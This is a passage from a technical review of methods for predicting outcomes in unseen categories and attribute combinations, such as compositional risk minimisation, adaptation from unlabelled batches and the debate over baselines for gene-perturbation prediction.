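Mahajan and colleagues used six benchmarks. In five, they removed one combination from the training and validation data, left the test data unchanged, and repeated this for every combination. In the sixth, NICO++, the training data already lacked 23 of the 360 combinations, so they removed those from the validation data too. They fine-tuned pretrained networks and compared CRM with seven other methods: ordinary training, invariant risk minimization, group DRO (which concentrates on the combination with the highest loss), LC and sLA (which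 correct a classifier's scores for correlations between outcome and context), VREx (which penalises differences in loss between groups), and Mixup (which trains on blends of cases).

The table gives the accuracy on whichever combination a method handled worst, in per cent, averaged over the choices of held-out combination.

| Dataset | Outcome | Context attribute | Ordinary training | Best other method | CRM |
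|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water | 43.0 | 77.3 (sLA) | 78.7 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 39.0 | 67.8 (group DRO) | 81.8 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 60.5 | 68.2 (LC) | 73.4 |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words or none | 7.5 | 55.0 (sLA) | 58.7 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Eight demographic groups | 55.9 | 65.7 (LC) | 67.9 |
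| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object | Six settings | 35.3 | 37.3 (VREx) | 40.3 |

CRM has the highest average on all six datasets, but its leads on Waterbirds and NICO++ are within the margin of error. It was not the best method for every held-out combination. When the training data lacked cats indoors, ordinary training reached 80.3 per cent accuracy on its worst combination, while CRM reached 73.3 per cent. CRM's accuracy over all test cases was also about two percentage points below sLA's on Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

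Without the correction in step 3, CRM uses the biases learned in training, and its worst-combination accuracy fell from 78.7 to 55.7 per cent on Waterbirds and from 81.8 to 58.9 per cent on CelebA. Using the true test shares in step 4 raised overall accuracy on CelebA from 91.1 to 94.3 per cent but reduced worst-combination accuracy from 81.8 to 34.1 per cent, because rare combinations then carried little weight.

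A harder version of CelebA added glasses, hats and earrings as attributes, making 32 combinations. On the worst combination, CRM reached 63.2 per cent, compared with 34.3 for LC, the next-best method, and 0.9 for ordinary training. CRM had separate energies for each attribute, while the other methods had to treat the four context attributes as one attribute with 16 values. Only one of the 32 combinations was missing at a time, so the claim that a few combinations are enough for a huge grid rests on the proofs and simulations.

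Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data*, use essentially the same assumption to generate the missing images. They trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on CelebA without any blond women. The model had seen blond hair only on men, and some of its "blond women" had beards. Its images scored 41 out of 100 for matching the requested attributes, compared with 97 for a model that had seen all four combinations of hair color and gender. The score rose to 85 when they added a training penalty for cases where the contributions of the two attributes failed to add up.

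Gaudi and colleagues then trained a classifier on the improved synthetic images. Its accuracy on its worst combination was 80.7 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for CRM with blond women held out, but its overall accuracy was lower, at 84.1 per cent compared with CRM's 93.0 per cent. The comparison is rough because they took CRM's figures from the original paper and used a smaller network.

### When attributes interact

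The assumption of additive energies fails if a brand changes how the disease looks. Suppose brand B's software smooths away the bright tissue that the disease produces, so that only 30 per cent of diseased patients on brand B have bright scans. The three observed combinations are unchanged, so CRM still predicts 94 per cent.

| Brand B scan | Disease probability according to CRM | True disease probability |
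|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Dull | 0.11 | 0.58 |

If half of the patients have the disease and CRM diagnoses it in everyone with a bright scan, it is right 40 per cent of the time, worse than tossing a coin. No amount of training data would reveal the problem, because additive energies can fit any three distributions in a two-by-two grid. Engineers can check for it in a larger grid. With three diseases and three brands, CRM needs five well-chosen combinations, so engineers who have a sixth can predict it from the other five and compare the prediction with the actual data.

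Interactions between attributes may explain why some combinations are harder than others. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that certain pairs of attributes, such as size and height in one set of images, were much harder for models to recombine than others. It offers the speculative explanation that these attributes interact causally, an idea it credits to Montero and colleagues. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Montero and colleagues that recombination becomes much harder when factors interact, so its tests vary the kinds of interacting factors.

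One remedy is to include the interactions in the model and collect more combinations. Yi and colleagues extend the hull condition to models with interaction terms. With three yes-or-no attributes, suppose every pair can interact but there is no further effect of all three together. Seven combinations then determine the eighth:

(1,1,1) = (1,1,0) + (1,0,1) + (0,1,1) − (1,0,0) − (0,1,0) − (0,0,1) + (0,0,0)

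With five such attributes, the minimum rises from 6 to 16 of the 32 combinations. With only two attributes, if they can interact freely, the fourth combination can't be inferred from the other three.

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, instead restrict the form of the interaction. In their setting, every training case has at most one active factor, such as a single drug, and the task is to predict the outcome when several are active. Their model is, in its simplest form,

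outcome = separate effect of each drug + *g*(weighted sum of the doses + noise)

The curve *g* can be nonlinear, so the drugs can interact. The noise is inside *g*, so a patient on one drug with a high noise value can have the same input to *g* as a typical patient on two. The spread of outcomes among patients on single drugs therefore contains information about combinations, much as patients with naturally high hormone levels did in the earlier dose example.

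Šola and colleagues prove that this identifies the outcome distribution for every combination of doses already seen separately, if the part of the outcome containing *g* always rises or always falls with the noise and some further conditions hold. They report good predictions for untested drug combinations and for the settings of machine-learning models. But their neural network does not enforce all the proof's conditions, and it is hard to tell from single-drug data whether the model has the right number of interaction terms.

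## Using data from the new category to adapt or abstain

Most of the methods so far fix their prediction for brand D before its first scan arrives. Once the machine is running, the hospital has scans from it, and later some diagnoses. The hospital cannot distinguish the low world from the high one using scans alone, so a method that uses scans without diagnoses still needs an assumption about how a new category's inputs relate to its outcomes. Only labelled cases can show that the assumption is wrong.

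### One unlabelled case

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, work out when a model can classify a single unlabelled image from outside the training support. They assume two groups of hidden variables generate every image. The invariant variables determine the label, and their values in the new image also occurred in training. The changing variables, such as the camera angle or the background, do not affect the label, and only their values fall outside the training support. This is the invariance assumption applied to hidden variables, so the remaining problem is to recover the invariant variables from one image.

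If the changing variables can alter every pixel, as a new camera angle does, the shift is dense. No part of the image is then safe to compare directly with training images, so the theorem limits how far the changing variables may move. It also requires the invariant variables to have finitely many possible values, such as "cat" and "dog". Suppose that at the edge of the training range the closest cat and dog images are 6 units apart, and that an image moves by at most 1 unit for each unit of change in the hidden variables. A cat photographed 2 units beyond that edge is within 2 units of some cat image at the edge, and therefore at least 4 units from every dog image there. Explaining it as a dog would take a shift of at least 4 units. The method chooses the label that needs the smallest shift, so it answers "cat". The general condition is

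shift beyond the training range ≤ (distance between classes) / (2 × greatest rate of change)

which allows shifts of up to 3 units here.

A shift is sparse if the changing variables affect only some of the pixels, as when a cow stands on the moon instead of in a meadow. A brand D machine that prints its logo in a corner of the scan causes a sparse shift, while one with different contrast throughout causes a dense one. The size of a sparse shift doesn't matter, because the unaffected pixels still look like training data. But those pixels must be enough to determine the invariant variables, and they aren't if damage to the top stroke of a 7 makes it look like a 1. They must also depend on one another, as the parts of a cow do, so that the model can find them.

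Kong and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with two classes, using 10,000 training points and one new case per run. Their method was 69 to 78 per cent accurate under dense shifts and 70 to 76 per cent under sparse ones, while a model trained only on the original data performed close to chance. The theory predicts that the guarantee for dense shifts should fail beyond some distance, but accuracy stayed near 70 per cent over most of the range. With only 50 runs per setting, each figure has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the test is too small to locate that distance.

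The contrast is clearer in a test on photographs, where Kong and colleagues added noise to patches of different sizes and applied TENT, an existing adaptation method. Errors rose steeply as the noise got stronger when the patches were large, but hardly changed when they were small.

### A batch of unlabelled cases

A batch of scans from one machine also shows how common each kind of scan is. Marginal transfer learning gives this information to the model. Blanchard and colleagues used it in the blood-cell classifier described earlier. Müller and colleagues analyse when it helps, and their version has two neural networks. The first converts each input in the batch into a list of numbers and averages the lists, so the order of the inputs doesn't matter. The second takes this average and the features of one case, and predicts that case's outcome. Training pairs each labelled case with other inputs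 from the same category and adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error. The model doesn't use the category's name, so it can process a batch from a new category like any other.

Müller and colleagues state three criteria:

1. The batch provides information about the outcome beyond what the case's own features provide.
2. The batch provides information about the category beyond what the case's own features provide.
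3. The category provides information about the outcome beyond what the case's own features provide.

They prove that criterion 1, the goal, requires both criteria 2 and 3. A batch can provide information about the outcome only through the category, so there is no gain if the link between batch and category or the link between category and outcome is missing.

Suppose two known brands are equally common. On brand A, 80 per cent of scans show a small spot, and the probability of disease given a small spot is 0.1. On brand B, only 20 per cent of scans show a small spot, but the probability of disease given one is 0.5. If a scan shows a small spot and its brand is unknown, it comes from brand A with probability 0.8, so the best prediction is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If 15 of 20 other scans from the same machine also show small spots, the odds in favour of brand A exceed a million to one,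 and the prediction becomes 0.10. If only 5 of the 20 do, the prediction becomes 0.50.

Criterion 2 fails if every scan carries the manufacturer's logo, because a single scan then reveals the brand. Criterion 3 fails if a small spot means disease with probability 0.2 on both brands. The batch still identifies the brand, but the prediction is 0.2 either way, which is why context gives no gain under covariate shift. Müller and colleagues warn that if the model is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, a batch can appear to help under covariate shift even though a better model would not need it.

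Criteria 2 and 3 are sufficient if the batch identifies the category with certainty, but may not be otherwise. In a counterexample with three categories, two have identical inputs but different outcomes. A batch can identify the third category, but it cannot distinguish the first two, which require different predictions.

For a new category, the summary acts as a descriptor measured from its cases. If half of brand D's scans show small spots, the network has to interpolate between brands A and B. Linear interpolation would give a disease rate of 0.3 for small spots. The criteria test whether a batch is informative across a given set of categories, but they do not guarantee that brand D fits that linear relationship.

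The experiments by Müller and colleagues cover both favourable and unfavourable cases. The percentages below show how often a network identified the category correctly.

| Data | Batch size | From one input | From a batch | Did the batch improve outcome predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 32 | 85.5–90.8% | 100% | Yes |
| Artificial images | 128 | 43.8–50.0% | 98.0–99.6% | Yes |
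| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 4 | 86.2% | 98.5% | No |
| PACS (pictures in four styles) | 4 | 99.7% | 100% | No |

The artificial points form five clouds. Within each cloud the outcome rises with the input, but clouds with larger inputs have lower outcomes, so a single line fitted to all the points slopes downward, an example of Simpson's paradox. A model with access to a batch learned the rising lines and did better on a cloud left out of training. These models were linear, which suits the data. More flexible networks sometimes failed when the left-out cloud was at either end of the row.

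In the artificial images, the task was to predict an object's size plus a constant that differed between settings, and the batch again helped in held-out settings. A single PACS picture is enough to identify its style, so a batch provided almost no extra information. In OfficeHome, the batch helped identify the category, but even a model given the category's name predicted no better than one without it.

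### A sequence instead of an average

Averaging a large batch can hide a few informative cases. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2024) therefore feeds the earlier inputs one by one to a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. For each new case, the transformer can give more weight to the most relevant earlier inputs. These inputs have no labels and must come from the same category or from one that changes slowly.

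The theory resembles that of Müller and colleagues. With no earlier inputs, an ideal model of this kind predicts like one trained on the pooled data. As it receives more inputs from a known category, its predictions approach those of a model trained for that category alone, which is an improvement if criterion 3 holds.

Gupta and colleagues study new categories in data with two labels, where the cases with each label form a normally distributed cloud. A long unlabelled sequence shows where the two clouds are, but not which label belongs to which. Suppose that on the one known brand, healthy scans have an average brightness of 2 and diseased scans an average of 6. Brand D's scans form clouds around 3 and 8, with the same spread and equally many scans in each. If the cloud at 3 is healthy, brand D differs from the known brand by 1 and 2 units, a distance of about 2.2. If the cloud at 8 is healthy,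 it differs by 6 and 3 units, a distance of about 6.7. The algorithm chooses the closer match, and they prove that this is correct for every new category that lies closer to some known category than to any known category with its labels swapped. If brand D's software inverts brightness, so that the healthy scans form the cloud at 8, the algorithm will get most patients wrong, however many unlabelled scans it has.

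The table shows average accuracy in new categories, in per cent. The averaging method is an earlier system called adaptive risk minimization.

| Task | Ordinary training | Average of 100 inputs | Sequence model, no inputs | Sequence model, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters by new writers | 79.3 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
| Digits at new angles | 94.2 | 95.5 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 68.6 | 59.7 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
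| Photographs with new corruptions | 31.8 | 31.0 | 38.3 | 39.2 |

The handwriting results match the theory. Without earlier inputs, the sequence model is about as accurate as a model trained the ordinary way, and 25 samples of a person's writing are enough to raise its accuracy to 87.2 per cent. At the new hospital, the sequence model has a large lead even before it sees any other images from there, so adaptation can't be the reason. The type of network doesn't explain the lead either, because the same transformer trained without context was only 50.1 per cent accurate. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context helps the network learn useful features that it doesn't learn through ordinary training.

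### Recent experience

A driver who turns the wheel of an unfamiliar car immediately sees how it responds, whereas an unlabelled scan never shows whether the patient was ill. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) use this kind of feedback from driving in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, length, drive train and other properties were. They then trained on the 400 or so most ordinary cars and tested on the remaining 100, which include a tiny racing kart and a heavy pickup truck.

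SPARC trains two driving programs at once. The expert receives the car's properties, and one part of its network condenses them into a short list of numbers. The adapter instead receives the last 50 steps of observations and actions, and learns to reproduce the expert's list by minimizing the squared difference. It copies the rest of its network from the expert. Only the adapter drives in the test, so the software doesn't need the car's properties as input.

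The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar cars that completed a lap, averaged over three training runs.

| Program | Information besides the current observation | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 |
| History only | Recent steps | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| RMA (trains expert and adapter in turn) | Recent steps | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100 |
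| SPARC | Recent steps | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 |
| Oracle | The car's true properties | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 |

The Oracle was the fastest program with familiar cars on all three tracks, but on two of them it completed laps with fewer unfamiliar cars than any other program. This is probably because Grooten and colleagues chose test cars with unusual properties, so the Oracle received numbers unlike those in its training data. Even when a descriptor correctly identifies a new category, a model can predict badly if it has to extrapolate from that descriptor.

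The basic program cannot recognise the car from its recent behaviour, yet it completed laps with 95 per cent of the unfamiliar cars on Grand Valley and was slightly faster than SPARC on the rallycross track. Much of the ability to drive a new car therefore comes from training on 400 different ones. Adaptation matters most on the long and difficult Nürburgring.

Inferring context from experience can also reveal changes that the descriptors do not record. After a game update altered the simulator's physics, fewer than 5 per cent of the unfamiliar cars on Grand Valley failed to finish when SPARC drove them. The figure was about 10 per cent for the Oracle, whose list of car properties contained nothing about the update.

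The longer 2025 version of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* reports that, in simulated robots exposed to unfamiliar winds, a history of 50 steps worked better than shorter or longer ones. It also reports that when the adapter drove during training, it later completed laps with 89.0 per cent of the unfamiliar cars on the Nürburgring, compared with 85.4 per cent when the expert drove instead.

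### A few labelled cases

Engineers with labelled cases from brand D could train a new model on those cases alone. The old data are useful if they reduce the number of new labels needed. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) studies when this happens.

In their main example, three digits *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₃ predict a fourth digit, *Y*. In the training category, *Y* is *X*₁ − *X*₂ plus noise, keeping only the last digit. In the new category, it is *X*₃ − *X*₂ plus noise, again keeping only the last digit. The noise is zero 91 per cent of the time. The search for a separating set fails because no set of digits that helps to predict *Y* does so in the same way in both categories. But both categories use the same noisy subtraction, and the only change is that *X*₃ replaces *X*₁. An engineer who knows this can learn subtraction from the old data, apply it to *X*₃ and *X*₂,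 and be right 91 per cent of the time without any labelled cases from the new category.

An engineer who doesn't know which digits matter can try every possibility. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim count the candidate predictors in an earlier version of the paper. There are 1, 3, 6 and 6 ways to choose an ordered list of zero, one, two or three digits. Pairing each list for the old category with each list of the same length for the new one gives 1 + 9 + 36 + 36 = 82 predictors. Another 16 use only data from the new category, for a total of 98. The engineer trains all 98 and keeps the one that does best on held-out labelled cases from the new category.

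This takes few labels. If the digits are independent and evenly spread, the correct predictor should get about 18 of 20 held-out cases right, while a predictor that uses the wrong digits should get about 2 right. Learning the subtraction table from the new category alone would take far more labels, because even if the engineer knew which two digits mattered, seeing all 100 pairs would take about 520 cases on average.

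The method can also combine several mechanisms. Suppose the old data show how to find the larger of two numbers, the smaller of them and their difference, and the new task is to find their greatest common divisor. None of the three operations does this alone, but repeating them does. For 12 and 8, the smaller number is 8 and the difference is 4. For 8 and 4, both results are 4. For 4 and 4, the difference is 0, and the answer is 4. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call such a chain a circuit, and they prove that the extra error from having to discover it is at most of the order of

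√(*L*³ log *L* / *n*)

where *L* is the length of the shortest circuit that works and *n* is the number of labelled cases from the new category. Doubling the length therefore takes at least eight times as many labels for the same guarantee. Adaptation is fast if *L* is small compared with the cube root of *n*.

Adaptation is slow if the new category has a mechanism that the old data do not contain. For example, *Y* may be a coin toss in every known category, whatever the value of *X*, but agree with *X* 90 per cent of the time in the new one. The old data are no help here, so the engineer has to learn the rule from new labels.

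The theory assumes discrete variables without hidden common causes. Every combination of their values must have positive probability in both categories, so the new category cannot introduce new combinations. Trying every circuit becomes impractical as circuits get longer, so Jalaldoust and Bareinboim train a neural network to search for one. In their experiments, the network learned quickly when the old data contained the right mechanisms and slowly otherwise, as the theory predicts. Its accuracy on the divisor task was close to that of a model given the correct circuit.

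### Recognising that a category is new

If the adaptation methods' assumptions look doubtful, the software can abstain from predicting or switch to a more conservative model. It first has to detect that the category is new. If the file records the brand, a lookup is enough. Otherwise, the software has to infer from the inputs that something has changed.

Müller and colleagues measure how far a new batch's summary lies from its five nearest neighbours among the training summaries. Their software raises an alarm if this distance exceeds the 95th percentile for held-out data from known categories, so about 5 per cent of batches from known categories trigger false alarms.

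They tried this on Colored MNIST, whose hardest test reverses the usual link between colour and answer. The software used an accurate model that relies on colour until the alarm went off, then switched to a model that uses only shape. Each batch contained 1,024 images.

| Model | Accuracy in known categories | Accuracy in the new category |
|---|---|---|
| Colour model | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Shape model | 72.8% | 73.1% |
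| Switching, based on a batch | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Switching, based on one image | 84.0% | 14.0% |
| Best possible | 85.0% | 75.0% |

Switching based on a batch lowers accuracy by half a percentage point in known categories, about what we would expect from 5 per cent false alarms, and does not lower it in the new one. The score based on one image is almost useless. Its accuracy of 14.0 per cent implies that it flagged only about 6 per cent of the new images, barely more than its false-alarm rate. Every combination of colour and digit also occurs in training, so the change in their proportions can be detected only from a batch.

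Without an alarm, the engineers would have to use one model for every image, and the shape model would be the better choice if more than about 16 per cent of the images came from the new category. But Müller and colleagues could easily obtain a shape model because they trained it on images whose colours were unrelated to the answer, which engineers with only the known categories would not have. Invariant risk minimization failed to learn a shape model from those categories, as an earlier section described.

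A second test used hourly bicycle rentals, with the seasons as categories and winter left out of training. The batch score separated winter from the other seasons perfectly, with an AUC of 100 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for a score based on single inputs. But the mean squared error of the model that used the batch rose from 2.09 to 5.7 in winter, nearly as high as the 6.08 of the model without it. Detecting winter did not make the predictions for it much more accurate, so declining to predict may be the better response.

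An alarm of this kind responds to unfamiliar inputs, which are not always the ones that cause errors. Suppose that 60 to 80 per cent of scans from each known brand show a small spot, and that the disease rate is 0.2 for small spots and 0.6 for large ones. The table gives three invented versions of brand D.

| Version of brand D | Share of small spots | Disease rate, small and large spots | Alarm? | Model's predictions |
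|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves different patients | 30% | 0.2 and 0.6 | Yes | Correct |
| Blurs its images | 95% | 0.35 and 0.6 | Yes | Too low for small spots |
| Serves patients who already have symptoms | 70% | 0.5 and 0.9 | No | Far too low for both |

The last version is the most dangerous because its scans look exactly like those from a known brand. The batch summary is therefore close to familiar ones, and the software gives no warning. The model predicts an average disease rate of 0.32, but the true rate is 0.62. A larger batch would only make the match with the known brands look more certain.

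Labelled cases could expose the error, since about 10 of 20 patients with small spots would have the disease instead of the expected 4. But if the brand's name is in the file, a lookup flags all three versions at the first scan, before any patient has a diagnosis. The brand is therefore worth recording even if the model does not use it as an input.

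## How these assumptions fare in predicting the effects of unseen gene perturbations

In a typical experiment, cell biologists use a tool called CRISPR to silence one gene in some cells, or to raise its activity, and then measure how active thousands of genes are in each cell. This change is called a perturbation. The perturbed gene is the category, and biologists create thousands of these categories. The outcome is the average change in each measured gene's activity compared with unperturbed control cells. According to Valence Labs' *Grounding Perturbation Prediction in Biological Knowledge*, humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form nearly 200 million pairs, and each pair could be tested in hundreds of cell types. No laboratory can run all these experiments, so researchers want to predict the results.

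### Three tests and what each one assumes

*TxPert* (Wenkel, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses three tests, which differ in what was unseen in training. Each test has a simple baseline that follows directly from an assumption.

| Test | What the training data lack | Assumption | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen single gene | Any perturbation of this gene | Genes are exchangeable, or descriptors link the new gene to known ones | Mean response to all training perturbations |
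| Unseen pair | The two genes perturbed together | The two effects add up | Sum of the two single effects |
| Unseen cell type | Any perturbation in these cells | A gene has the same effect in every cell type | The gene's mean effect in known cell types |

An unseen single gene is like brand D, so a model needs either a descriptor or the average over known genes.

An unseen pair is a new combination of values already seen. Suppose that activating gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and activating gene B triples it. Biologists usually work with logarithms of activity, and adding the two effects on that scale predicts a sixfold increase when both genes are activated. The pair is the fourth corner of a rectangle whose other corners are the control cells and the two single perturbations, so it lies in their affine hull.

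In the last test, the cell type is new, but researchers have data on its unperturbed cells. These cells, together with perturbed and unperturbed cells of a known type, again make three corners. Filling in the fourth, the perturbed cells of the new type, means assuming that perturbing the gene has the same effect across cell types.

### Simple rules against large networks

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compares seven neural networks with baselines of this kind. Five are foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) pretrained on gene activity in large collections of cells. The other two are CPA and GEARS, which uses the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of what genes do. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues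 added a linear step that converts their output into gene activity.

For the test on pairs, the researchers used data on K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, in which biologists had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the networks on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then had them predict the other half. They measured error as the distance between predicted and observed activity over the 1,000 most active genes, and repeated the test with five random splits. All seven networks had substantially higher errors than the additive baseline, which used no data on pairs.

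Additivity holds for most of these data. Of the 124,000 possible combinations of a pair and a measured gene, 5,035, or about 4 per cent, departed from it clearly enough to count as interactions. None of the networks found these interactions, which additivity misses, better than a "no change" baseline that always predicts the activity of the control cells. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT predicted the same activity whatever the perturbation.

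To test predictions for unseen single genes, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three data sets in which biologists had silenced genes, two from K562 cells and one from RPE1, a line of retinal cells. They left out CPA, which cannot predict for unseen genes, and scFoundation, because the data lacked most of the genes it requires. None of the five remaining networks consistently beat the mean response or a linear model.

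The linear model has to solve the one-hot problem, since an unseen gene has no coefficient of its own. Its formula is

predicted activity = *b* + *gWp*

where *b* is the measured gene's average activity over the training perturbations, *g* is a list of ten numbers that describes the measured gene, *p* is a list that describes the perturbed gene, and *W* is a matrix fitted to the training data. Nobody has silenced the new gene, but the other experiments recorded its activity, so it already has a list *g* as a measured gene. The model uses this list as its *p*. In other words, it assumes that genes whose activity rises and falls together have similar effects when silenced.

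Suppose for simplicity that each list holds one number, 0.3 for a known gene and 0.6 for the new gene. If the model predicts that silencing the known gene puts some measured gene 0.2 below its average, it will predict that silencing the new gene puts that measured gene 0.4 below its average. With only ten numbers per gene and dozens or hundreds of known perturbations, the span condition is easy to meet, but the prediction is right only if effects are linear in these numbers.

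Earlier comparisons had used weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (Roohani, Huang and Leskovec, 2024) compared GEARS with CPA, the "no change" rule and a model that spreads effects through an estimated gene network, but not with the mean response. The developers of scGPT included a linear model, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that it apparently predicted no change for every unseen gene, which is the default that a row of zeros produces when the intercept represents the control cells.

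They also tried the networks' internal descriptions of genes as *g* or *p* in the linear model. With these, the linear model did at least as well as GEARS and scGPT did with their own final layers, but not consistently better than it did with lists computed from the training data. The version that took *p* from perturbation experiments in another data set, for example from RPE1 cells when predicting for K562 cells, consistently beat all the others.

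A gene can have a list *p* in the other data set only if it was a target there. It is therefore new only in the cells at hand, which makes the test closer to predicting the effects of a known gene in a different cell type. The gain shows that effects carry over between cell types, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that predictions were better for genes that behaved more similarly in the two.

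Their study covers only four data sets, all from established cell lines. They did ask the networks' developers to review the study's code, which makes a simple mistake in running the networks less likely.

### The dispute over scoring

The mean does surprisingly well for a forecast that averages over hundreds of genes and contains no information about any particular one. Wenkel and colleagues explain this by a general stress response. When a cell loses an important gene, it tends to stop growing and start recycling its contents, whichever gene it was. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) also found, on ten data sets, that simple averages performed comparably to CPA, GEARS and scGPT. In the random-effects model, this corresponds to a large overall mean and small category effects. The mean is then an accurate forecast, but it can't help a biologist choose which of 50 untested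 genes to silence, because it is the same for all of them.

Miller, Mejia and colleagues replied to the critics in October 2025, arguing in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the metrics are mainly at fault. To measure how well a metric is calibrated, they compare uninformative predictions, such as the mean, with a positive control that ought to do well, called the interpolated duplicate, and calculate a "dynamic range fraction". Across 14 data sets and 13 metrics, squared error and the usual correlation with the observed changes were often poorly calibrated, while weighted and rank-based metrics were better. On the well-calibrated metrics, deep networks beat the mean, "no change" and linear baselines, and in some cases even the additive one.

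A formula in *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a real answer can lose to the mean. Suppose a biologist silences the same gene in two batches of cells and uses the first batch to predict the second. Let the prediction give weight *a* to the first batch and 1 − *a* to the average response to all perturbations. The expected squared error is

(1 − *a*)²*s*² + *a*²*v* + noise in the second batch

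where *s*² is the squared size of the gene's own effect, beyond the average response, and *v* is the noise in the first batch. If *s*² is 1 and *v* is 4, the average alone adds 1 to the error, while an actual repeat of the experiment adds 4. The best weight is 0.2, which adds 0.8.

In real data on K562 cells, Huang and colleagues found the lowest squared error at the same weight, 0.2. But as they increased the weight further, the correlation with the second batch kept rising, as did the share of the 20 most affected genes that the prediction identified. Noise matters so much because, as *Needles in the Haystack* explains, only a tiny fraction of genes changes meaningfully, while every measured gene adds noise to the total. *Diversity by Design* (2025) therefore gives more weight to biologically important genes in both scoring and training.

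Two of the critics, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), responded in the slides for a November talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*. They accept that systematic effects inflate the mean's score on the usual correlation, but point out that the alternatives have drawbacks. A score restricted to the most affected genes contains no negative examples, so it cannot penalise a model for predicting changes in genes that stay the same. Measuring each response relative to the average perturbation removes the shared part, but leaves it unclear what a good baseline would be.

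A public contest in 2025 used a faulty score. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, asked teams to predict the effects of silencing genes in human embryonic stem cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that one of the three scores, which measured whether predictions for different genes were distinguishable, rose when a team simply made its predicted changes larger. Almost all models did worse than the baseline on another score, the mean absolute error. The winning team combined a pretrained network with simple statistics such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that a simple model dating from 1970 came 15th in the contest, which had more than 300 final entries.

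*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a different fault in scoring. Many methods predict one average profile per perturbation. The scoring software copies that profile once for each observed cell, and a statistical test then treats the copies as independent measurements. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6, although the prediction is the same. Even with the "no change" baseline, which predicts the average of the control cells, 69 per cent of the genes appeared to change significantly.

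*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, partly reconciles the two sides. It measures how much of the achievable score a suitable simple baseline already captures for each perturbation. Across nine data sets and six kinds of test, baselines nearly solved about 40 per cent of the evaluations, while about 30 per cent remained resistant to them. The networks it tested (scGPT, GEARS and PRESAGE) beat the baselines on the resistant perturbations. They identified which genes respond and in which direction, but not by how much. Most test sets contain so many easy cases that an overall average hides this gain.

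Resistant perturbations are mainly those whose effects differ most from the average response, as expected, since a forecast based on exchangeability is worst for the least typical categories. The same gene can be resistant in one cell type and easy to predict in another, so there is no fixed list of difficult genes.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the measurements than about how to interpret them. Both accept that perturbations share a large common response, that the mean captures much of it, and that conventional scores reward capturing it. Miller and colleagues do not dispute that the networks lost on those scores. It remains unclear whether the gene-specific information the networks seem to contain is accurate enough to be useful, and the answer depends on the application. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment may need only the right ranking, while someone estimating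 the effect of a dose needs magnitudes, which the networks did not recover. The 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question unsettled and recommends choosing scores to suit the intended application.

### Which descriptors help

In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) separated the description of a gene from the model that uses it. They tested more than 600 models. In their main comparison, they varied only the descriptions and kept the same simple predictor, which averages the effects of the known genes whose descriptions are most similar to that of the new gene. The data came from four cell lines with about 2,000 perturbations each: K562, RPE1, the liver line HepG2 and the immune-cell line Jurkat.

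The choice of description made a large difference. The ten best all came from prior knowledge, such as networks of known interactions between genes, lists of gene functions, or written summaries that a language model had turned into numbers. The best used STRING, a public network of protein interactions. Descriptions based on gene activity, protein sequences or DNA did less well, and some were no better than the simple baselines. On K562 cells, the best description closed 77 per cent of the gap between the error from predicting the mean and the estimated limit set by experimental noise.

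On the small data set with 100 activated genes, Cole and colleagues also saw no clear benefit from foundation models. Differences emerged only with thousands of perturbations, which helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. The title of their paper is a little misleading if one takes "foundation model" to mean a large network trained on cells, since the descriptions that did best came from knowledge biologists had already collected.

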